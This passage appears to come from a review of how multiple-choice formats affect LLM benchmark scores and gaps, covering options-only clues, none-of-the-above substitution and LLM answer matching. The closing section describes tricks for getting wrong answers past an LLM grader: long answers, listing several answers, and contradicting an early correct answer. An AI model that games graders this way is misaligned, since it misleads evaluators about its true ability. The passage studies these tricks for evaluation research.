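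Chandak and colleagues' 83% is for this repaired version. Namjoo and colleagues explained part of that result with six measurements of each answer, such as its length, how much it hedges and how many negations it contains. Using only these measurements, a logistic regression, a very simple kind of classifier, told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones.

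It is hard to say how much of this is a flaw. The questions are about misconceptions, so "no" is often the right answer, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. Many options are also full sentences that a well-informed model can judge true or false without seeing the question.

The BenchMarker study tried to distinguish answers chosen using shallow clues from answers chosen by inferring the question. By majority vote, its three strongest models picked the right option on 83% of TruthfulQA questions from the options alone (coincidentally the same figure as Chandak and colleagues'). The researchers also had the models guess the missing question. When they set aside the cases where the guess was right, only 6% of the questions remained. This probably understates how often the models relied on shallow clues. They guessed the question after choosing an answer, and TruthfulQA's options often restate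 the question, so a correct guess doesn't show that the model used it to choose.

### Whether models use the clues when they have the question

A trained classifier can show that clues exist, but not that a model relies on them when it can see the question. Chandak and colleagues gave the entropy question, with its ten options, to Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model calculated the entropy change of the gas, 2.88 J/K, but left out the surroundings and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K. It did not choose the one option without a unit.

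Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this on a larger scale, using pairs of questions that have the same two options but opposite answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "the rain", and each is right for one of the questions. A model that ignores the question must get half of these questions right, whatever clues the options contain.

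To avoid writing new questions, they searched 7,611 existing ones from six tests of science and common sense. They linked two questions whenever the right answer to each meant the same as a wrong option in the other, then selected as many linked pairs as possible without using any question twice, which gave them 820 questions. They ran twelve models on the original questions and on the paired set, reasoning that a model that relied on clues much more than the others would rank lower on the paired set.

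No model fell far in the ranking. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so if there were no ties, only four pairs changed order with five examples and three with ten.

This is good evidence that clues did not determine the ranking, but much weaker evidence about the size of the gaps, which can shrink while the order stays the same. In the earlier example, two models that could solve 50% and 40% of the questions scored 80% and 55%, because only the stronger one made good use of the options. On a paired set where neither can use them, they would score 75% and 70%. The gap falls from 25 points to 5, and tau is still 1. Balepur and Rudinger noticed that higher-ranked models tended to do better from the options alone, which could widen the gaps in this way.

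Namjoo and colleagues' check on TruthfulQA has the same limitation. They removed the question pairs that contributed most to the imbalance in style until their simple classifier scored 52%, which left 476 of 790. Fourteen models' rankings on the cleaned and full sets had a rank correlation of 0.915. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned set, so the cleaning changed the ranking little more than random removal would.

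### A score for what the question adds

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, tried to remove the influence of the options from the scoring itself. They compute the probability of each option x twice, once with the question Q and the other input C (the list of options, when the format includes one), and once with C alone. Their score, the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question or NPSQ, is

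NPSQ = (ln P(x | Q, C) − ln P(x | C)) / (−ln P(x | C)).

The numerator is a correction already common in separate scoring, and the denominator is the largest value it could take. The score is 0 if the question does not change the option's probability and 1 if it makes the option certain. Suppose one option has a probability of 0.50 without the question and 0.55 with it, while another rises from 0.10 to 0.40. Ordinary scoring picks the first option. NPSQ picks the second, which scores 0.60 compared with 0.14 for the first.

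Cho and colleagues also estimated how often the options influence a model's choice more than the question does. They split the difference between the model's two most probable options into the part present without the question and the part the question added. The part present without the question was larger in roughly 20% to 40% of cases when the model saw all the options together, and in 50% to 60% when each option was scored separately.

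These preferences can help or hurt accuracy. With all the MMLU options in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B was right in 60% of the cases where the options influenced its choice more than the question did. When each option was scored separately, it was right in 32% of such cases. Clues in the options don't necessarily explain all of the correct answers in the 60%, because the question may have favoured the same option less strongly.

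NPSQ resists irrelevant options. Cho and colleagues replaced one distractor in each HellaSwag question with "Hello, everyone." Llama 3.1 8B chose this greeting 93% of the time under ordinary separate scoring, because it is very probable text, but almost never under NPSQ. That result follows from the formula, since no question makes the greeting much more likely, so it doesn't establish that NPSQ is a better measure of understanding. NPSQ may also penalise a right answer for being plausible even without the question. It changed some rankings among the three models that Cho and colleagues compared, but three models are too few to tell whether ordinary scoring exaggerates gaps.

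### Equal and unequal use of clues

The effect of clues on a gap depends on which models use them. Take two models that can solve 60% and 40% of the questions on MMLU-Pro. On the rest, each either guesses blindly, with a success rate of 10%, or uses the clues as well as Chandak and colleagues' classifier did, with a success rate of 41%. (This assumes that clues are as common in the unsolved questions as in the others.)

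| Which model uses the clues | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 64.0% | 46.0% | 18.0 |
| Both | 76.4% | 64.6% | 11.8 |
| Only the stronger | 76.4% | 46.0% | 30.4 |
| Only the weaker | 64.0% | 64.6% | −0.6 |

The same clues can widen the gap by two thirds, narrow it by a third or eliminate it, so we can't infer even the direction of the effect from a high options-only score. Model size is not a reliable guide either. Cho and colleagues found that larger versions of Qwen2.5 were generally less influenced by the options when each was scored separately, but sometimes more influenced when all the options were shown together.

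The most direct evidence on the gaps between models comes from BenchMarker. Balepur and colleagues ran ten models on twelve benchmarks, then dropped the questions they had flagged for shallow clues. The ranking did not change. GPT-5, the best of the ten, went from 87.8% to 87.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Lite, the worst, from 53.0% to 52.5%, so the gap between them grew from 34.8 points to 35.2. The flagged questions weren't easier for the models, which averaged 73% on them across the benchmarks, compared with 77% on the others.

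Clues of this kind probably contribute little to the gaps between those ten models. But the researchers dropped only questions that models could answer from the options without also guessing what the question was. A model can also use the options after reading the stem, by ruling out one of the wrong size or sign and choosing among the rest, and a test that deletes the stem cannot detect this.

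## Twenty-seven models shown the options before reasoning, after it, or not at all

To detect that kind of elimination, an evaluator has to keep the stem and vary when the model sees the options. Raman and colleagues did this with 27 models on 15 benchmarks, in a study first released in 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Some were reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The others were ordinary models, which reason in writing only when prompted to.

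| Presentation | What the model sees while it reasons | How it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options first | The stem and the options | Names a letter |
| Free response | The stem alone | Writes its own answer |
| Options after reasoning | The stem alone | Sees the options once it has an answer, then names a letter |
| Options only | The options alone | Names a letter |

When the options came after the reasoning, ordinary models had to pick a letter immediately. Most reasoning models can't do that because they reason before every answer, so they reasoned a second time with the options in view, which partly defeats the purpose of withholding the options at first. The Qwen3 models were the exception because their reasoning can be switched off.

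### Converting and grading the questions

Ten of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests. Many of their questions make no sense without the options, so Raman and colleagues removed those that contain phrases like "which of the following" or stop mid-sentence. This cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130 and left 63% of a collection that includes ARC and OpenBookQA.

The other five benchmarks were free-response tests, so they needed distractors. For school mathematics, competition mathematics, and questions about what a short program will print, the researchers used existing multiple-choice versions, whose distractors are wrong answers given by 60 open models. The researchers made options for AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, in the same way. Their own economics test, STEER-ME, generates its options with a program.

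They graded answers with a program rather than a second model. Each model put its final answer in a marked box, and the program compared the contents with the answer key. For formulas, it checked whether the difference between the two simplified to zero. For numbers, it rounded the key to as many decimal places as the model had given and required an exact match, so 3.142 is wrong if the key is 3.14. The published code is stricter with whole numbers. It treats "12" as 12.0, which has one decimal place, so "12" is wrong if the key is 12.3.

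The comparison between free response and options first therefore covers only four-option questions whose answers a program can check this way. It provides little evidence about history or law. Strict grading also lowers free-response scores but not multiple-choice scores, so it can make the options look more helpful than they were.

### The measure of exploitation

Let A_MC be a model's accuracy with the options first, and A_FT its accuracy in free response. Raman and colleagues define exploitation as

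E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k.

E is the accuracy left over after the allowance for blind guessing described earlier.

In the simple model of a score used earlier, A_FT is s, the share of questions a model can solve unaided, and A_MC is s + (1 − s)g, where g is its success rate on the others. Substituting these gives

E = s + (1 − s)g − 1/k − s + s/k = (1 − s)(g − 1/k).

So E is the share of questions the model cannot solve, multiplied by how much better than chance it does on them.

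A model that scores 62% in free response and 92% with four options has E = (0.92 − 0.25) − 0.62 × 0.75 = 0.205, or 20.5 points. Blind guessing accounts for the other 9.5 points of its 30-point gain. The implied g is 0.30/0.38 = 0.79, which is very high, since ruling out two distractors every time and then guessing would give only 0.50.

Rearranging the definition shows what E does to the gap between two models:

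gap with options = (k − 1)/k × free-response gap + (E₁ − E₂).

Chance correction multiplies both sides by k/(k − 1). The corrected gap then equals the free-response gap if the two models have the same E, and is larger if the stronger model's E is higher.

E is a poor measure of skill with options, though, because it depends on how many questions a model can't solve without them. Two models with g = 0.50 are equally good at using the options, but if one can solve 40% of the questions without them and the other 80%, their values of E are 15 points and 5. A very strong model may have a low E only because it could solve most of the questions without the options.

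### How much the options helped

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher with the options first than in free response, and the difference was larger for reasoning models. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with the options first. OpenAI's o3 could gain less than 23 points, because it scored 77.34% in free response. If it scored 90% with the options first, its E would be 7 points.

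Small models often did worse with the options than without them, perhaps partly because the researchers took the distractors from wrong answers that 60 other open models gave. A small model's own mistake is quite likely to be among these, and if it is, nothing in the options indicates an error. A stronger model that makes a rarer mistake will find its answer missing and can try again.

Raman and colleagues publish these scores model by model, without averages for the two groups. But if reasoning models gain more from the options on average, their lead over ordinary models must be larger with the options than in free response, by the difference between the average gains. The chance level alone doesn't explain this, since most of the open reasoning models also had a higher E than any ordinary model. For questions with short, checkable answers, this is good evidence that multiple choice overstates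 the advantage of reasoning models.

How the models used the options is less clear. A model can calculate an answer, find that it isn't listed, and choose the nearest option, as Gemma 3 27B did with the entropy question. Raman and colleagues looked at the cases where a model was wrong in free response but right with the options. Choosing the nearest option explained only about 23% of these cases for reasoning models, compared with 59% to 86% for the Gemma 3 models.

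The 23% also limits how much of the rise strict rounding could explain. If the program rejects a correct answer for having one decimal place too many, the right option will usually be the nearest one, so the case will fall within that 23%. Suppose the model that went from 62% to 92% had really solved 69% of the questions, but the program rejected 7 points' worth of correct answers. Its true E would be about 15 points instead of 20.5, which is still large.

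Raman and colleagues suspect that the models work backwards from the options or eliminate the unlikely ones. With a numerical problem, a model that reasons at length can substitute each option into the equation to see which fits. This takes mathematical ability, but it is often far easier than finding the solution, and someone with a new problem will have no options for the model to test. Options can also help more innocently, by clarifying which quantity or form of answer is required, but the measure counts this as exploitation too.

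In the summary of the ICML version, Raman and colleagues add that making the distractors harder did not reliably solve the problem. They also found that the wrong option a model chooses is often a misleading guide to the mistake it made. This makes results harder to interpret on tests whose distractors each correspond to a known error, because a model may have made a different error and then chosen from the options available.

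### Reasoning first, options afterwards

Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice is still a good proxy for free response if the model does all its reasoning before it sees the options. In that case, the model can't test the options against the problem, and the evaluator still gets a letter that is easy to grade.

Some models are bad at matching their own answer to a letter. Qwen2.5-32B was right in free response and then named the wrong letter 67.5% of the time, compared with 0.78% for Llama 3 8B. Much of the gap between these two models in this format could come from matching answers to letters.

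To allow for such errors, Raman and colleagues gave each model credit for a question if it was right either in free response or after seeing the options after reasoning. This gave each model two attempts, but the three largest ordinary models still scored higher when they saw the options first. So did the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off for the second step, by a wider margin. Both groups' extra accuracy must have come from seeing the options while they reasoned.

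The same check found no such advantage for reasoning models that got a second round of reasoning. They did better under the combined score than when shown the options before reasoning. This doesn't rule out exploitation, because they could use the options in the second round and had more chances to be right.

### The options without the question

Raman and colleagues also removed the question and asked the models to reason about the options alone. Reasoning models scored 12.63 points higher than the others. Most models beat chance on the benchmarks that began as multiple-choice tests. Scores below chance came mostly from the converted free-response tests, where something about the distractors led the models to choose them.

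The researchers then applied none-of-the-above substitution, which replaces one option with a statement that no other option is correct. They replaced the right answer in a quarter of four-option questions, making the new statement correct, and a wrong answer in the rest. A model that always chooses the new statement therefore scores 25%, the same as chance. With this change, the reasoning models' lead fell to 5.29 points.

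The fall from 12.63 to 5.29 shows that reasoning models got more out of the original options than ordinary models did, and that the substitution removed much of this advantage. The models could not see the question in either condition, so neither figure measures a difference in problem-solving, and the fall is not evidence that an unfair advantage had inflated that difference.

Another explanation is possible. Without seeing the question, reasoning models chose "none of the above" 55.82% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. Ordinary models chose it 30.05% of the time. A model that chooses it more than half the time has fewer chances to use any clues in the other options.

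A rough calculation suggests that this habit could account for the whole fall. Suppose ordinary models score 25% from the options alone, and reasoning models score 37.63% because they recognise the right option on 17% of questions and guess on the rest. Substitution removes a quarter of the right options, which would reduce the lead to 8.4 points even if no model chose "none of the above". If the reasoning models also chose it on 55.82% of questions, regardless of any clues, their lead would fall to 3.7 points. The observed lead of 5.29 points is between these two figures. If the reasoning models had chosen it only on questions where they saw no clue, their lead would have been about 11 points.

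Using clues in the options need not be a shallow trick either. In a study of how reasoning models take multiple-choice tests, Balepur and colleagues ran twelve models on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning helped the models more when they saw the question than when they saw only the options. It raised accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test with the question, but in only 15 without it. Longer reasoning added very little. When GPT-5 Mini and two other models answered SuperGPQA directly, they scored about the same with and without the question, but when they reasoned first, they scored clearly higher with it.

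Balepur and colleagues also read 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC. When a model guessed the missing question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the right option, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Explanations that relied on shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number, tended to lead to wrong answers. The explanations may not show how a model reached its choice, although they passed several checks for consistency. If they are roughly right, some of the reasoning models' 12.63-point lead came from reconstructing the question, which requires knowledge of the subject. That would also help explain the fall after substitution, because the right option is often the best clue to the question.

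### None of the above with the question in view

When the model can see the question, replacing the correct option with "none of the above" tests something closer to problem-solving. A model that has worked out the answer should choose "none of the above" because its answer isn't listed, while one relying on recognition or elimination may pick whichever remaining option looks best.

Raman and colleagues tried this by letting reasoning models work on the question stem first, then showing them the options with one replaced. Every reasoning model scored lower than when it saw the ordinary options first, and the smaller models lost more, which widened the gap between large and small models. The researchers interpret this to mean that larger models are better at exploiting options even when the right one is missing. A simpler explanation is that the larger models had more often solved the problem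 before seeing the options.

Two other studies from 2025 used the method on full questions and included both kinds of model. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the right answer in every question with "None of the other answers", which was then always correct. It used 13,346 questions from MMLU and 950 from UNED-Access 2024, a set of university entrance questions that has never been public. Both sets were in English and Spanish.

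All the models lost accuracy, but by very different amounts. On MMLU in English, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 86% to 40%, widening the gap between them from 3 points to 25. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model further trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, scored 6 points below Llama 3 70B on the original questions but 30 points above it on the modified ones, at 60% to 30%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the original questions hide much of the difference between reasoning models and other models.

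But their design makes that difference look larger than it is. Since the new statement is always right, a model that always chooses it scores 100%, and a model that tends to avoid it is heavily penalised. The weakest model scored 3% on the altered MMLU questions, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so ignorance alone can't explain its score. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues found in *Wait, that’s not an option* that models often choose an invalid option when no valid one is available, and that models trained to be helpful and obedient do this more often than base models. How readily a model rejects a whole list of options therefore depends partly on its training in following instructions. Part of the difference may also arise because the reasoning models in *None of the Others* reasoned before answering, while the prompt did not ask the ordinary models to.

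In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) used a fairer design. They replaced a random option with "None of the above", as Raman and colleagues did, so always choosing it earns no more than chance on the altered questions. They also left about 20% of MMLU questions unchanged because one of the distractors was a second-best answer, which would become correct if the best answer were removed.

They first had 18 models answer directly, with five solved examples in the prompt. The average score fell from 70.8% to 58.5%, but the spread between the highest and lowest scores narrowed only from 28.0 points to 26.1. Gaps between individual models changed much more. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was 2.1 points behind the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on the original questions and 12.1 points behind on the altered ones, which suggests that the original scores overstated the smaller model's ability.

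When Elhady and colleagues had 14 of the models reason in writing about MMLU and its variants, the two trained on R1's reasoning lost 2.0 and 2.5 points, while the other twelve lost an average of 5.7. The table compares how far reasoning models led ordinary ones in all three studies, using averages of the published scores for the two studies that showed the question.

| Test | Question shown? | Lead with original options | Lead after substitution |
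| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raman and colleagues' benchmarks, options only | No | 12.6 | 5.3 |
| MMLU in English, right answer always replaced | Yes | 16.7 | 36.9 |
| UNED-Access 2024 in English, right answer always replaced | Yes | 8.4 | 33.4 |
| MMLU and variants, random option replaced | Yes | 21.4 | 24.8 |

The reasoning models' lead shrank only where the models could not see the question. In the other three rows it grew, in log-odds as well as in points. Each of those rows has only two reasoning models, and the increase of 3.4 points in the fairest design is small. Still, these results do not support the idea that removing the right option shows the lead to be a product of test-taking skill. A later version of the Spanish study, summarised in UNED's *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, also found that models trained to reason lose less, and that a model's size does not reliably predict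 how much it will lose.

This seems to contradict the comparison with free response, where reasoning models exploited the options more. In the simple model, a substitution that made the options useless would lower a score from s + (1 − s)g to s + (1 − s)/k, a drop of E. The reasoning models' smaller drops in *WiCkeD* would then mean that they exploit the options less.

But a model can still use the options after the substitution. It can test each one against the problem, find that they all fail, and choose "none of the above" without having found the answer itself. A reasoning model that works this way would score only slightly lower after the substitution, but much lower with no options at all. The drop also includes questions that a model can solve but gets wrong because it tends not to reject every option, which has nothing to do with exploitation. Free response avoids both problems, so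 if the grading is sound, it is the better check on whether multiple choice overstates the gap between models.

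## GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro answered in free text

Raman and colleagues' grading program works only for numbers, formulas and other short answers. To grade answers written in words, Chandak and colleagues use answer matching, in which a second language model checks whether a response means the same as a reference answer. They tried it on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options.

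### How answer matching works

The model under test receives only the stem (the question without its options), reasons with no length limit and puts its final answer between two markers. A second model, the matcher, receives the stem, that final answer and the text of the correct option as the reference. It outputs 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the share of 1s.

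An answer matches if it contains at least as much information as the reference. An answer of "Labrador" therefore matches a reference of "dog", but not the reverse. Numbers must agree to within 1%, so 3.142 matches 3.14, a match that Raman and colleagues' stricter program would reject.

The matcher can grade an answer without solving the problem. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an MMLU-Pro question about how the wavelengths emitted by doubly ionised lithium compare with those of hydrogen. If the reference answer is "decreased by a factor of nine" and the model writes "one-ninth as long", the matcher only has to recognise that the two phrases mean the same.

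A judge model without a reference answer has a harder task, because it has to grade the response using only the question. For the lithium question, it has to apply the rule that the wavelengths shrink with the square of the nuclear charge, which is three for lithium. A judge that can't do this may accept a fluent wrong answer.

Checking an answer directly is sometimes easier than matching it to a reference answer. If a model has to draw a network whose shortest path has a given length, countless networks are correct, so measuring the path is simpler and more reliable than comparing the drawing with one reference network.

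### Scott's pi

Counting how often a grader agrees with the true grades can flatter a useless grader. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that marks everything correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues use Scott's pi, which allows for the agreement expected by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)².

Pₒ is the share of responses on which two graders agree, and m is the average share they mark correct. Pi is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

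Suppose human graders mark 50 of 100 responses correct, and another grader marks the same 50 correct plus 30 more. They agree on 70 responses, so Pₒ = 0.70. The average share m is (0.50 + 0.80)/2 = 0.65, which makes Pₑ = 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. Then

π = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.34.

A grader that rejects one of the 50 correct answers and accepts two incorrect ones scores 0.94. The grader that marks every answer correct when the model is right 70% of the time scores −0.18.

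Cohen's kappa, a better-known measure, would be 0.40 in the example with 30 extra acceptances. Chandak and colleagues avoid it because, for the same observed agreement, kappa rises as the shares of answers that the two graders accept move apart, so a grader that is too generous gets a higher score.

### Matchers, judges and multiple choice on MATH

MATH is a collection of competition problems whose answers a program can check, so the correct grades are known. Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest problems, then compared the results of several grading methods against the program's verdicts.

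| Method | Scott's pi |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option marked true or false on its own | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice, side by side | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, separate scoring | 0.07 |

DeepSeek V3 goes from 0.72 without a reference answer to 0.98 with one, and since the model is the same, the improvement comes from the reference. A matcher with 1/400 as many parameters does almost as well.

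When the model saw all the options together, 85% of the disagreements between its multiple-choice and free-response results were questions it got right in multiple choice but wrong in free response. Combined with its true score of about 52% and an agreement (pi) of 0.26, that share implies a multiple-choice score of about 76%. If the model had guessed blindly among four options whenever it couldn't answer a question, it would have scored only 64%, with a pi of about 0.75, so the options must have helped it much more than lucky guesses would.

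The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice, though, because a matcher grades the same response that the program graded, while multiple choice requires a new response to a different prompt. A model that tries a hard problem twice may succeed only once, so pi would fall below 1 even if the options gave no help.

Pi also measures agreement question by question, so it can be low even when a method gets the average right. When the model had to mark each option true or false, and got credit only if it marked all of them correctly, it scored about 50%, very close to its true score. But pi was only 0.43, because the model often succeeded on different questions from those counted in its true score. The experiment graded only one model, so it can't show how any of these methods affects the gap between two.

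### Human grades for the two science and knowledge tests

No program can supply true grades for GPQA Diamond or MMLU-Pro, so Chandak and colleagues graded responses by hand. The responses came from four models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on. All four answered every GPQA Diamond question, which gave 792 responses. For MMLU-Pro, they chose 800 questions, balanced across subjects, and gave 200 to each model.

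Two of the researchers graded each response independently, using web search and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response and five minutes on each GPQA Diamond question, which had four responses. They also rated each question from 1 to 5 on whether it was specific enough to answer without options, and on whether it had a single right answer apart from paraphrases. They kept only the questions that both graders rated at least 4 on both counts, which left 126 from GPQA Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro.

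On these questions, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Even Qwen3-4B, with reasoning off, came close. Judges without a reference did clearly worse. When DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made errors as judges, more than 80% of those errors were accepting a response that the humans had rejected.

The human graders also compared responses with the answer key instead of solving each problem themselves, so a judge that correctly noticed an error in the key would be marked wrong for disagreeing with them. Removing questions with several right answers makes this less likely, but the results are better evidence that matchers can replace human graders than that the graders were always right.

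### Scores and ranks without the options

Chandak and colleagues then tested 17 models, none newer than mid-2025. On the 126 GPQA Diamond questions, scores fell by more than 20 points without the options, and the best model reached 60%. For a model that scores 60% in free response, blind guessing accounts for only 10 points of that drop. The rest must come from models using the options in better ways than blind guessing, or from correct answers that the matcher rejected, though the validation suggests there were few of those.

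All 17 models wrote more when they were given the options. They usually seemed to solve the problem first, and if their answer wasn't listed, they tried again or tested the options one by one. The extra writing cost so much that answer matching was generally no more expensive than multiple choice, even including the matcher's fee.

Some models changed rank significantly in free response. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, while R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies train proprietary models mainly for conversation, while developers of open models are judged more by multiple-choice scores. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Small changes in rank mean little here because a score of 60% on 126 questions has a margin of error of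 about 9 points either way.

Chandak and colleagues plot the models' scores but don't report the spread for either format, and it can't be worked out from the text. Their study is good evidence that multiple choice changes how models rank, but it doesn't settle whether the format exaggerates the differences between them.

### The same questions in both formats

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, do report the scores needed to calculate the spread. They kept the questions from MMLU-Pro and MMMU (college-level questions about images) that still made sense without options, and tested the same models with and without the options. They also made a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of free-response factual questions, by adding five wrong answers to each question. The table corrects for chance by assuming ten options for MMLU-Pro, four for MMMU and six for SimpleQA,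 although a few MMLU-Pro and MMMU questions have a different number.

| Test | Range with options | Range in free response | Spread with options | Spread with options, chance-corrected | Spread in free response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro, three models | 71.0% to 87.3% | 61.4% to 85.9% | 16.3 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| MMMU, four models | 54.4% to 80.9% | 33.5% to 69.5% | 26.5 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
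| SimpleQA, four models | 34% to 77% | 3% to 49% | 43 | 52 | 46 |

On MMLU-Pro, the models' scores were closer together with answer options. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini gained almost exactly what blind guessing would give, while Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest, gained nearly 6 points more. The spread in log-odds was also smaller, at 1.06 with options and 1.34 without. On MMMU, the chance level explains almost all of the difference between the spreads with and without options.

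The SimpleQA result depends on the scale. After chance correction, the options widen the spread from 46 points to 52, but in log-odds they narrow it from 3.4 to 2.3, because Qwen3-4B's score rises from almost zero. These results don't support a general rule that options exaggerate gaps, though three or four models per test are too few to refute one. They also fit poorly with Raman and colleagues' finding that reasoning models gained most.

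A much clearer case of overstatement comes from training. Liu, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts images, by rewarding it for right answers to 5,000 multiple-choice questions. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 39.5% to 47.4% with options but fell from 21.1% to 20.4% without them. The multiple-choice test therefore showed an improvement of 8 points in a model that had become no better at producing answers. The 7-billion-parameter version hardly changed on MMLU-Pro in either format, but on MMMU it gained 4.8 points with options and lost 4.3 without.

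Practice with the format also affects free-response scores. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, trained GLM4-9B on questions in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank and free response. The share of test questions it could answer in all four rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. Extra training on multiple choice alone mainly improved multiple-choice scores. So a low free-response score may partly reflect difficulty retrieving or stating information the model has learned.

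The MMLU-Pro comparison also helps interpret tests that replace the right option with "None of the above". When Liu, Li and colleagues did this, Llama 3.3 70B scored 22.9%, although it answered 61.4% of questions correctly with no options. The spread between the three models grew to 47.2 points, and reluctance to reject every option must account for a large part of that.

### Questions that need their options

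Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024), in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, give "Which of these is a prime number?" as an example of a question unsuitable for free response, because without the options it has infinitely many right answers. They had a language model rate questions for their suitability, from 1 for "Which of the following statements is correct?" to 10 for a question asking for the first law of thermodynamics. Using these ratings and a simpler yes-or-no check, they kept 23,839 of 41,955 questions from nine benchmarks.

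Chandak and colleagues applied the same kind of rating to MMLU-Pro and kept only questions rated at least 8, which left 5,500 of about 12,000. They sampled 800 of these, and 493 passed the human check. If the sample is representative, a little more than a quarter of MMLU-Pro suits answer matching as it stands. They kept a larger share of GPQA Diamond, 126 of 198 questions. Liu, Li and colleagues used a less demanding check by a language model and found 48.9% of a sample of MMLU-Pro usable.

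The free-response version of MMLU-Pro keeps most questions with numerical answers but drops many in law, psychology and history, so it tests science and mathematics more heavily than the original. A fair comparison of the formats has to use only the remaining questions in both. Otherwise, a model that is strong in law could fall behind other models simply because law questions were removed.

Skipping the filter causes a worse problem. Suppose two models can answer 60% and 40% of GPQA Diamond questions when they understand what is being asked. If 72 of the 198 questions are unclear without the options, and the matcher marks every response to those wrong, the scores drop to 38% and 25%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 13. Multiple choice would then appear to exaggerate the gap, even though the gap shrank only because the free-response test included unclear questions.

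Searching for telltale phrases is a weak way to find questions that depend on their answer options. Khatore and colleagues removed questions containing phrases such as "which of the following", but this filter kept all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, including the 72 that at least one of Chandak and colleagues' two human graders did not approve.

Chandak and colleagues argue that unclear questions act as noise, so they may do little harm when the aim is only to rank models. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, since Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B dropped considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking on the full set of questions but not on the filtered set. Some models may be better than others at guessing what form of answer is expected when a question is unclear.

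### Rewriting instead of discarding

Liu, Li and colleagues rewrite questions so that fewer have to be discarded. One question asks what Goya was doing when he created a certain work, and the right option is "working as the court painter to the king of Spain". The rewritten version asks what professional position he held. Rewritten numerical questions specify the unit and form of the answer. A program can then grade 79% of MMLU-Pro, and a language model is needed only for the rest. On 600 responses from four benchmarks, this combination graded 98.5% correctly, compared with 97.3% for a language model grading everything.

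Rewriting a question as free text can restore some of the help that the options gave. Asking for Goya's position reveals that the answer is a job, which rules out two of the original distractors, political exile in England and studying antiquity in Rome. About a fifth of the MMLU-Pro questions keep their options after rewriting, as statements to mark true or false, so they still test recognition.

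Liu, Zheng and colleagues did this on a larger scale with six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. They kept a question only if at least three of four language models judged it suitable, which left 11,842 questions. Other models then reviewed every rewritten version. People checked a sample and found that 97.8% of the rewrites preserved the meaning, but only 91.7% preserved the answer and 90.7% made sense on their own. These rates are good for training data but less suitable for measuring a gap of a few points, because when a rewrite has the wrong answer attached, every model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

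### Getting a wrong answer past the matcher

A model could try to cheat by giving a vague answer or by listing several answers in case one matches. Chandak and colleagues did not test this. Their instructions allow a response to include additional correct answers, while Myrzakhan and colleagues' instructions tell the matcher to reject any response with conflicting statements. Chandak and colleagues recommend reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that excels only under answer matching.

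Khatore and colleagues tested three such tricks on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. They had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B write long answers, offer several answers when unsure, or put the right answer early and contradict it later. Four models served as matchers. The tricks lowered average scores in nearly every case. The exception was Gemma 2 2B, a matcher so lenient on GPQA Diamond that it sometimes marked every response in a group correct.

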